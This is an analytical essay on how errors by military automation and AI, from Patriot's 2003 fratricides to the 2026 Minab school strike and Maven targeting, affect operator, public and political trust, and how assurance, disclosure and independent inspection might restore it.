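The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed eight and probably the ninth. But two of its 11 engagements, nearly one in five, mistakenly killed friendly aircrew. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties.

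All these figures are correct, but different ones matter to different people. Troops under missile attack care most about the nine missiles. Pilots had to fly past up to 60 batteries, and for them the danger came from their own side. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so Hawley says the order took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still had similar restrictions in 2017.

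The Defense Science Board found several problems rather than blaming a single part or crew. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share a common air picture. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but over Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended fixing the IFF, improving the links between systems and giving operators more control.

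The Army then accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, put similar incidents into its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before and that operators still left their posts before becoming proficient. The same kinds of mistake still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Giving operators more control changes little if they lack the skill to use it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

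The Army had reasons for doubt long before 2003. Hawley describes reports of near misses during the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automation in air defence. A specialist on the Army's later inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board's finding about the IFF supports his wider point that people knew of important weaknesses. He says the Army was so pleased with Patriot after 1991 that it became complacent and cut its crews' training and experience. Some of the confidence that the Army lost in 2003 was therefore unwarranted.

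### How the diagnosis chooses the remedy

Patriot crews accepted wrong information from their system, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes misread largely correct information in 1988. They mistook Iran Air Flight 655, which had 290 people aboard, for an Iranian F-14 fighter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

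This diagnosis protected confidence in Aegis and directed attention to how crews behave under stress. It did not lead to punishment, and a memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) called for withdrawing the administrative censure that the inquiry had produced. But the computer could be right and still hard to use. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from small displays and track how it changed. Stress training would not have fixed that weakness.

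| Where investigators find the fault | Who loses confidence | Likely remedy | What the remedy can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | Operators, and anyone the machine could harm | Repair, restrict or withdraw it | Training that taught crews to accept its errors |
| **Operator** | Commanders, in the crew | Retrain, replace or punish | A display that will mislead the next crew |
| **Interface** | Operators and buyers, in the design | Change what the screen shows | Too little time to read any screen |
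| **Organisation** | Other services and senior officials | Change rules, training and command | A technical fault that will recur |

Everyone involved has a reason to prefer one of these four explanations. A manufacturer would rather the cause were operator error, and a commander would rather it were a failed part. The organisational explanation is often the least welcome because it implicates the people who ordered the inquiry. But the evidence on both Patriot losses supports all four.

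In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly Super Hornets in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, many problems contributed, some of them systemic, and an early enemy attack had put extra stress on both crews and equipment. Retraining or replacing the captain would therefore address only some of the causes. The admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending the report to dozens of Navy units so that they could change their own practices. That is a better remedy than a reprimand, provided those units also learn what the equipment was doing.

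### How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic system

Confidence can also grow, as it did after the US Air Force began fitting automatic ground-collision avoidance to its F-16s in 2014. Pilots had reason to distrust software that takes the controls near the ground, and Air Force researchers, among them Joseph Lyons and Nhut Ho, studied what persuaded them to trust it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) reports that test pilots' trust depended on an absence of nuisance activations, a recovery manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

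Ho, Lyons and colleagues then interviewed operational pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). In the study's first year, the pilots generally trusted the system, and reports that it had saved lives strengthened that trust. They also kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

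The count of saves is persuasive because each one is easy to verify. The aircraft was about to hit the ground, the recorder shows the recovery, and the pilot can tell the rest of the squadron about it. Patriot crews had no such feedback before 2003. Years without a wrong engagement could mean that the system was good at telling friends from enemies, or only that few situations had tested it.

Lyons and colleagues also compared novice and experienced F-16 pilots. Both groups trusted the system about equally, but the novices reported more potential for complacency. Measuring trust alone would have missed this difference.

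### Two recent test mishaps

During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea built the other. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters reported that both incidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

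The consequences were uneven. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The Navy office that bought the boats, which had already lost its admiral over a separate complaint, came under review after a series of setbacks. By late October, a draft Navy memo proposed cancelling BlackSea's boat for underperformance, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Looks To Cancel Orca XLUUV And GARC USV Programs*. Saronic, by contrast, won a production contract after moving from prototype to production in under a year, according to WorkBoat's *Saronic awarded $392 million Navy contract*.

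Nothing published shows that the Navy found BlackSea at fault or cleared Saronic. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause of the accidents or the paused contract, and buyers may have preferred one boat for other reasons, such as price. An operator about to work with either boat cannot learn from these decisions which combination of software and commands to avoid.

The mishaps also did not quickly settle who was responsible for such boats. Navy Times' *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (2026) reports that the Navy appointed a head for a new robotics office in December 2025 and removed her eight months later, while reorganising the office to correct years of dispersed accountability. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed its recommendations on consistent leadership and clearly defined roles as open. GAO had made them in March 2025, before the collision,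 so the organisational weakness was already known, though the collision may have made it harder to ignore.

The response to a crash the following year was narrower. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter built to fly alongside crewed ones, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt. The manufacturer, General Atomics, paused flights but continued ground testing, and declined to guess at a cause in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Investigators traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and balance, and flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes, as the company announced about six weeks after the crash in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

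The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the autopilot was new and designed for this prototype, so there was little reason to ground other aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November, uncrewed aircraft from the same Air Force programme were flying in formation and practising air-combat tactics. However, the public account of the fault comes from the manufacturer and omits the number of flights that tested the correction.

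### What restores trust after an error

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) describes a laboratory study similar to the vehicle-recognition example. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain near Fort Sill, a US Army post, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

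The timing of an attempt to repair trust also matters. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. After a robot made a mistake, an apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust it could restore people's trust. These messages worked if the robot gave them when it next asked people to follow it, but not if it gave them immediately after the mistake. For a military team, this suggests that a safety bulletin the day after a failure may do less to restore trust than an on-screen notice when the same conditions return.

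Neither study measured soldiers. The West Point cadets changed their answers more readily when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but they did not see it fail and then return after repairs, so their results can't show how long a loss of trust lasts. Still, if officers act on statements about testing, the service has a duty to make those statements true. "Extensively tested" should mean that testers have tried the repaired system in the conditions where it failed.

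### Responding to a failure

All these techniques can raise trust without making the system any better, so a service should find out what the system now deserves before it tries to reassure anyone. A sound response has six steps:

1. Limit use to conditions in which the fault is unlikely to do harm.
2. Preserve the data.
3. Find the cause.
4. Tell operators what failed and where.
5. Retest the machine and the team.
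6. Restore authority in stages.

The limit has to be set before anyone knows the cause of the failure, so it will often be too wide at first. It should be simple enough for a tired crew to understand, and someone should try it in a simulator before it reaches a unit, since the standby order in Iraq was a limit of this kind. Commanders need to ask what the limit leaves undefended. Taking Patriot out of a war could have led to deaths on the ground, whereas stopping test flights of a prototype does little harm.

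Investigators need the same records that are used to trace responsibility, plus the operators' conversations, and someone has to save them all before anyone restarts or updates the system. The RAF board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from witnesses from both countries, and it credited American cooperation for the accuracy of its findings. But the Defense Science Board warned that there is often too little data on such incidents to identify the exact cause.

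Investigators should keep the four possible diagnoses open until the evidence rules some out. On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six aviators survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported a consensus that a Patriot was to blame. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter. A service that had restricted its Patriots because of the first account might have weakened its defences without dealing with the cause.

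Operators need a specific account of the failure, and they need it soon. If they know that the software misses four out of five vehicles in woodland at dusk, they can search the picture themselves in those conditions. A warning that it "has had a problem with some imagery" gives them no way to act differently. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and the summary still did not explain the mistake.

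A few successful trials are weak evidence that a repair worked. By the zero-failure rule, testers need 59 flights without the fault to show that a fault which used to appear on one flight in 20 has become rarer. They can learn more from each flight by recreating the conditions that caused the fault, if they know them. They should also retest the operators, who may have become too suspicious of the repaired system or may assume that it no longer makes mistakes.

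The system can then regain authority through the same stages it passed through originally, starting with the shadow stage. Each stage should have a written condition for moving to the next. Otherwise an emergency restriction may last for years because nobody wants to sign off on lifting it.

### Hiding a fault and overreacting to it

In the earlier test on 1,000 vehicles, the vehicle-recognition software flagged only six of the 30 that were in woodland at dusk, but 919 of the other 970. Suppose an operator confirms 95% of the flagged vehicles and does not search for others, while an analyst working without the software finds 75% of vehicles, whatever the conditions. The service discovers the software's weakness and has three options.

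| Response | Vehicles confirmed in the same conditions | If all 1,000 vehicles move to woodland at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the fault and carry on | 879 | 190 |
| Withdraw the software everywhere | 750 | 750 |
| Switch it off only in woodland at dusk | 896 | 750 |

Hiding the fault does harm when conditions change, because operators still trust the software in the one place where they should not. Officials may be tempted to hide it anyway because doing so seems harmless as long as the enemy has not noticed the fault. If operators learn of the fault from rumour, they may not know where it lies and may start rejecting good flags over open desert. They will also have less reason to believe the next assurance that the system is safe.

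Withdrawing the software everywhere protects against the enemy's move but gives up about 145 vehicles in the conditions where the software works well. It also leads operators to believe the whole system is bad, which is as inaccurate as believing it is always right. Units that need the software may then stop reporting small faults for fear of losing it. Hawley also warns that a crew that distrusts the automation and insists on controlling each step could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

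## What failures do to public and political confidence

Operators can learn where a system fails and adjust how they use it, but most citizens never see the system and may first hear of it after it has helped to kill someone. They then form opinions about the weapon or software, the armed forces that used it, the government that ordered the operation and the company that supplied it. One event can affect these opinions differently. A citizen who learns that a missile hit a school because of an outdated target list may lose confidence in the armed forces but not in the missile, which hit the target they chose. If the government then denies the strike, she may lose confidence in the government too.

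How much a failure reduces confidence probably depends on how much harm it does, whether it looks avoidable, and whom people blame. How soon officials release the facts and whether anyone independent confirms them also matter. The most important recent case comes from the American war against Iran in 2026.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attack on Iran, an air strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that teachers had been phoning parents to collect their children when the explosions came. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026)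 reports that Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 people.

The evidence that American forces carried out the attack is strong. Stewart and Ali report that an initial US military inquiry reached that conclusion within a week. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile. Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that a UN fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the US was responsible and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. But President Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us."

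The strike also looks avoidable. The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, which still described a naval facility.

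That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The department had also cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that US forces must not attack.

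### What role AI played

Three explanations appear in the press, some with more evidence than others. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) summarises reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

The claim that the intelligence was outdated is well supported. The claim that warnings were ignored is less clear, because the only warning described in detail is the analyst's note, which apparently never reached the people who chose the targets, although their organisation could have connected the two systems. The claim of over-reliance on AI is the least supported, because nobody has published evidence that software produced a faulty output about this compound or that anyone wrongly accepted one.

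US forces certainly used AI in the campaign. The Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and other sources into one picture, the Pentagon's AI chief explained in a talk described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also helped staff choose units and munitions for each strike. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

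This leaves at least three possibilities for Minab. The software might have identified the building as military by itself. It might have taken the wrong entry from the database and moved it up the list. Or it might have had nothing to do with this target but, by speeding up the process, left people less time to check.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) offers evidence against the first possibility. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound would have been on a list analysts had compiled over decades, and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They blamed the people who missed the changes in the satellite images. Even a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school. But the article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and some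 of the sources were describing normal practice, so they could not rule out that Maven had ranked or displayed this target.

The third possibility is hard to judge from the pace alone. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't rule out serious review, because many people could review targets at the same time, and they could have reviewed fixed targets long before the war. The time someone spent on this compound in the last days before the strike, and the information they had, matter more. The Decoder reports that Central Command did review its targets before operations, but that it is unclear whether it used an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence.

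Software that compared old and new images might have caught the mistake, but software that only processed the existing database faster would have repeated it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause civilian deaths, and that AI can speed up this type of error. Lewis thinks it matters more whether anyone checks the results than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

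### Dividing the blame

Both suppliers have distanced their products from the strike. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That is compatible with the public evidence, but a lack of evidence of fault does not show that the software worked properly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei still thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. As the article points out, these statements are hard to reconcile. The principle is also a weak safeguard if the human approves nearly every suggestion.

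Suppliers may have little chance to find out more. Months earlier, after reports that US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had not discussed specific operations with the department. A supplier without access to operational records cannot tell the public whether its product contributed to a particular death. It could still say what its contract allows, which failures it knows about and whether it would support an outside inquiry.

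Research suggests that the public does not shift all the blame for a failure to the machine. *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, describes a survey experiment about missions that go wrong. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, but they also blamed its designers and programmers. In a real case, though, leaders and suppliers can each blame the other, and the public may not have the facts to decide between them.

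A company can also lose public confidence through its dealings with the government, even without an accident. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports a poll of 1,976 adults from 25 February, three days before the strike. In the poll, 47% said penalising Anthropic was government overreach, while 29% thought it was necessary for national security.

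### Nine months without published findings

The Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab by 26 November, according to O'Connor. The delay is due to more than a slow investigation. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reported in July that a general from outside Central Command had reviewed the strike. Lawmakers said the general had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held on to it since. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), but in July a Pentagon official said it was still going on.

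The delay may have had other causes. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of the intelligence. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), from a left-wing news site, reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

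The US responded faster after a drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, but only after journalists had challenged its first account. The case shows that the department can establish the basic facts quickly, though not that it used to volunteer them. Establishing them may be harder for Minab, where investigators could not visit the site.

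While Washington kept silent, others shaped the story. Iran restricted foreign journalists, cut off the internet and displayed the dead children in its propaganda. Its football team wore pins with the number 168, the official death toll at the time. Independent researchers filled some of the gaps, but their access was very different from the military's:

| Who examined the strike | Access to US military records | Findings published by late November |
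|---|---|---|
| The general from outside Central Command | Yes | No |
| Members of Congress | They had not seen the report by July | No account of the cause |
| The UN fact-finding mission | The US did not answer its requests | Yes, in September |
| Journalists and Airwars | Public sources and a few unnamed officials | Yes |

There is little doubt about whose missile it was. The role of AI, however, remains an open question because the people with the best access had published nothing, and the published accounts came from people who lacked the records that would show what Maven did.

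### Congress and the allies

Congress has lost some confidence in the Pentagon because of the strike. In March, more than 120 Democratic members wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how extensively the military had used AI in Iran. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account and a plan to prevent another such strike. Mike Rounds, a Republican like the president and a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, also told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information.

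The committee went further in its version of the annual defence bill, which would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation and other material, according to Amnesty International USA. Though only a draft, the bill shows what a legislature can do when requests fail. The limit would penalise him for withholding information and is not a judgement on Maven. The committee's proposals on autonomous weapons were also prompted by other things, including the argument over Anthropic, so they do not show how much Minab affected confidence in AI.

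The effect on allied governments is harder to trace. NATO agreed in 2025 to buy a version of Maven for its own command, so its members have a direct interest in whether the software contributed to the strike. They can ask about this in private, much as Britain and the US shared evidence after a Patriot missile shot down a Tornado. Their public statements about the war also reflect oil prices, military bases and their relations with Washington, so criticism of the war does not necessarily mean that an ally has lost confidence in Maven. Allies may also keep using the software because they have no replacement.

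### Why polls cannot isolate the effect of AI

In the first week of the war with Iran, PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reported that 56% of Americans opposed military action and 44% supported it, about the same level of support as in January. By July, 64% thought the war had not been worth fighting, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026). Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to think it had been worthwhile (61% against 10%).

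None of these figures measures confidence in military AI. The Minab strike happened on the first day of the war, so no poll could measure opinion between the start of the war and the strike. The death of Iran's leader that same day may also have affected opinion, as may the rise in petrol prices when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. *War with No Rally* (2026), a study of polls from the first two months, concludes that even the war's effect on Trump's approval cannot be neatly isolated, because other disputes were also affecting it. Isolating the effect of one strike would be harder, and isolating the effect of AI in that strike harder still, since many respondents may not have known that AI was involved in the campaign.

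Trust in Trump's military decisions was also low and divided by party before the war. AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026), based on interviews from 19 to 23 February, found that 92% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans had little or no trust in his decisions on nuclear weapons, with similar divisions over military force abroad. After the war began, AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran* found that 27% of Americans trusted him to make the right decisions on deploying force abroad, similar to the February figure. With 1,000 people in each poll, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance. Most people who would have lost trust because of Minab may also have had little trust to begin with.

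Confidence in the armed forces changes slowly and for many reasons. In Gallup's annual survey, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military fell from 74% in 2018 to 60% in 2023, and was 62% in 2025. Most of that decline came before large language models reached the battlefield. A lower figure after Minab could continue the earlier decline or reflect opposition to the war, and an unchanged figure would not rule out a loss of confidence in the military's AI.

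A survey experiment can separate these influences. Researchers could give everyone the same account of a strike on a school, but tell a randomly chosen half that an analyst relied on an old photograph and the other half that software did. Random assignment should make petrol prices and party loyalty affect both groups equally, so a difference in their answers would show the effect of naming the software. Detecting a difference of five percentage points with 80% probability would take about 1,570 people in each group. The researchers should ask separately about the software, the armed forces, the government and the supplier, because a single question about "trust" would combine opinions of all four.

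### Whether people object less to accurate machines

Polls show that Americans are wary of military AI, but the results depend heavily on the question. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them. In the ITIF poll, 49% wanted to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favoured deploying them.

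After Minab, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Military Use Survey* (2026) asked 2,200 people whether the military should adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. About 66% answered yes and 18% no. The question combines two uses, so someone worried only about surveillance would have answered yes. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports that 75% in the same poll wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions about lethal force, when the alternative was to leave them entirely to AI. Neither question covers software like Maven, which suggests targets for people to approve. The group that commissioned the poll campaigns for tighter rules.

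In July 2026, YouGov found that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did trust it. This is an opinion about AI in general, so someone could hold it and still want software to check whether a target has become a school.

Survey experiments give a better idea of what would change people's minds. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz reported two experiments with Americans. Participants were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they feared that others would do so, and of using them when this would protect US troops. Opposition in a poll that mentions neither circumstance may therefore be weaker than it looks.

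*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, reports a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans. The study examined three possible reasons for opposing autonomous weapons: that they cause accidents, that nobody clearly answers for the results, and that automated killing violates human dignity. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be compared with human-operated ones. The study found limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition. At least some of the public's aversion seems to fall when people believe that the machine makes fewer mistakes.

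This is encouraging for anyone who wants confidence to follow performance, but it does not show how people would respond to an actual disaster. Participants read about hypothetical weapons and could take the stated error rates as given. After a real strike, they would have to decide whether to believe the armed forces' figures, and they would see photographs of the dead. They would also need to know what to compare the machine with. If human error caused the Minab strike, someone who accepts that explanation might become more willing to use AI, even though the strike gives no evidence of how often the AI errs.

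Albergotti expects people to judge deaths caused by automation differently from deaths caused by humans, even if automation is safer overall, and cites self-driving cars. General Motors' Cruise stopped its robotaxis in San Francisco after one injured a pedestrian in 2023. But a human driver had hit her first, and California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits partly because they believed the company had withheld footage of its car dragging her. The case therefore reflects concern about disclosure at least as much as aversion to machines.

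### Whether publishing evidence helps

If people's attitudes depend on how often they think a system errs, publishing good test results should improve those attitudes, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In the West Point experiment, hearing about extensive testing affected whether cadets took advice but had hardly any effect on civilians. The experiment did not measure confidence in the armed forces, but it gives no reason to expect a press release about testing to have much effect.

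Honest evidence can also lower confidence. A report republished by Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which an earlier version of Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather. These results are too old to describe the present system and do not clearly apply to a fixed building chosen in advance, but they were a good reason for caution when they were current. Publishing such results should bring public confidence in the system closer to what its performance justifies.

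Secrecy has a legitimate purpose. If a service announced that its vehicle-recognition software fails in woodland at dusk, the enemy would know where and when to move. Technical complexity is another obstacle, since few readers would guess that half the flags from "90% accurate" software can be wrong. Publishing the whole assurance case would help experts but probably not most citizens, who would still need someone to tell them whether it was sound.

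Selective release does more damage because people draw conclusions from the reports that are withheld. Suppose a department completes 100 inquiries into accidents, and its AI was at fault in 40 of them. It publishes 50 of the 60 reports that clear the AI, but only five of the 40 that blame it. About 91% of the published reports then clear the AI, while 78% of the withheld ones blame it. A reader who knows about this practice should distrust the published reports and suspect that the AI was at fault in the withheld cases. She would often be right, but she would be wrong in the ten cases where the department had some other reason for secrecy.

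The Pentagon has talked about using AI in Iran when that served its purposes. Its AI chief described Maven's achievements at a Palantir conference on 12 March, less than two weeks after the strike. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, an article in the left-wing outlet Truthout, that the government disclosed using Elon Musk's Grok model in the strikes while defending his data centre in court. Neither disclosure helps the public judge whether AI contributed to the deaths at Minab. There may be innocent reasons for disclosing these facts and not others, since a court case has deadlines that an investigation lacks, but people who see only the favourable facts have reason to discount them.

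An independent inspector with access to secret records can partly solve this problem. She can read the assurance case, question operators and publish a conclusion without revealing weaknesses an enemy could exploit. To be credible, she needs the technical skill to find faults, a job that does not depend on the people she inspects, and the right to publish without their permission. The general who reviewed Minab came from outside Central Command, but could not stop Central Command from holding the report. The UN mission could publish but had no American cooperation. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has access and reports to Congress, but works within the department.

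Legislatures have more power, because they can hold closed hearings, demand documents and refuse funding. But members may defend or attack a system according to party, and few have time to study test data. A joint finding by members of both parties would be more convincing than a letter from one, particularly to voters who distrust the president or his opponents. A law requiring the government to send the committees every serious accident report by a fixed date would help, because the government could not then choose which ones to send.

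Inspectors and legislators cannot restore confidence if officials give them nothing to examine. Kane and Chaudhry note that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for reliable and controllable AI but does not name an office responsible for ensuring this or direct money to it.

Officials can also release facts in stages. Within a few weeks of a strike, they could say whether their own forces carried it out, whether AI helped to select the target and what they have restricted in the meantime. They could explain the cause once investigators have established it, and publish an independent summary if the full report must stay secret. The department could say whether Maven had suggested or ranked the Minab compound, and this would not tell an enemy how to deceive the system.

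## Weighing assurance against the speed of capability development

Operator trials, shadow flights and independent reviews all take time, and an armed force that waits for their results has to fight without the system. In the vehicle-recognition example, a careful operator confirms about 85 of every 100 military vehicles with the software and 75 without it. During testing, the team therefore misses ten more vehicles in every hundred than it would with the software, and some of them may fire on friendly troops. But nobody knew before the trial that a careful operator would do so well, or that an over-reliant one would also wrongly report 72 tractors, lorries and other objects as military vehicles.

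### The case for fielding early and learning

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI's behavior matches what its users intend. The department expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future. It wants to give operators new systems, gather their comments within days and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

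There are good reasons for this view. Existing methods also lead to mistakes. If outdated records and human error led to the strike on the school at Minab, as much of the public evidence suggests, delays in replacing those methods also harm civilians. Test results also go out of date. If a better model appears every six months, a three-month test takes up half the time in which the tested model is the best available. And no test range can reproduce everything a real enemy will do, so some faults will appear only in use, however long the testing lasts.

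The argument for early fielding is weaker on how much people learn from use. A unit discovers that the software has flagged a tractor when a drone goes to look, but it may never find out that the software missed a column of tanks under trees. Early fielding therefore gives quick feedback on false alarms and little on missed targets, unless someone regularly inspects a sample of the objects that the software did not flag. A unit at war is unlikely to do this without extra staff.

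### The case that assurance speeds adoption

The US Department of Defense once expected assurance to speed up its use of new technology. In 2022 it argued that "Responsible AI", its name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, would overcome hesitancy about AI and so speed its adoption, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress. Officials told GAO that the office in charge, the Responsible AI Division, was meant to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO noted in its 2025 report on test policy that the department had also called modernising testing crucial to getting weapons to troops faster.

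A service that fields a system before learning its faults can lose the use of it for much longer than testing would have taken. The Air Force was still restricting Patriot 14 years after Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. By contrast, F-16 pilots came to trust automatic ground-collision avoidance because it saved aircraft and rarely interrupted them.

However, people also adopt systems without such evidence. More than 100,000 people use Maven, and probably few of them have studied its test results. Soldiers mostly use what their commanders give them. Good tests should also reduce the use of bad systems, so total use is a poor measure of whether assurance works. Even so, under the January strategy, the department will base future funding mainly on how much people use each AI system and on its effect on missions. Measured by use alone, an operator who accepts nearly every flag would appear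 to be satisfied with the system.

### The case for making some functions wait

Even in war, some uses of AI should arguably wait for adequate evidence. The clearest candidates are those where nobody can stop or undo a failure, such as a weapon that selects and attacks targets while out of contact with its operators. Software that wrongly flags a lorry as a target wastes a drone flight if it is used for reconnaissance, but kills the driver if it controls a weapon. Every copy of the weapon runs the same software, so the mistake could happen in many places before anyone recalls the weapon.

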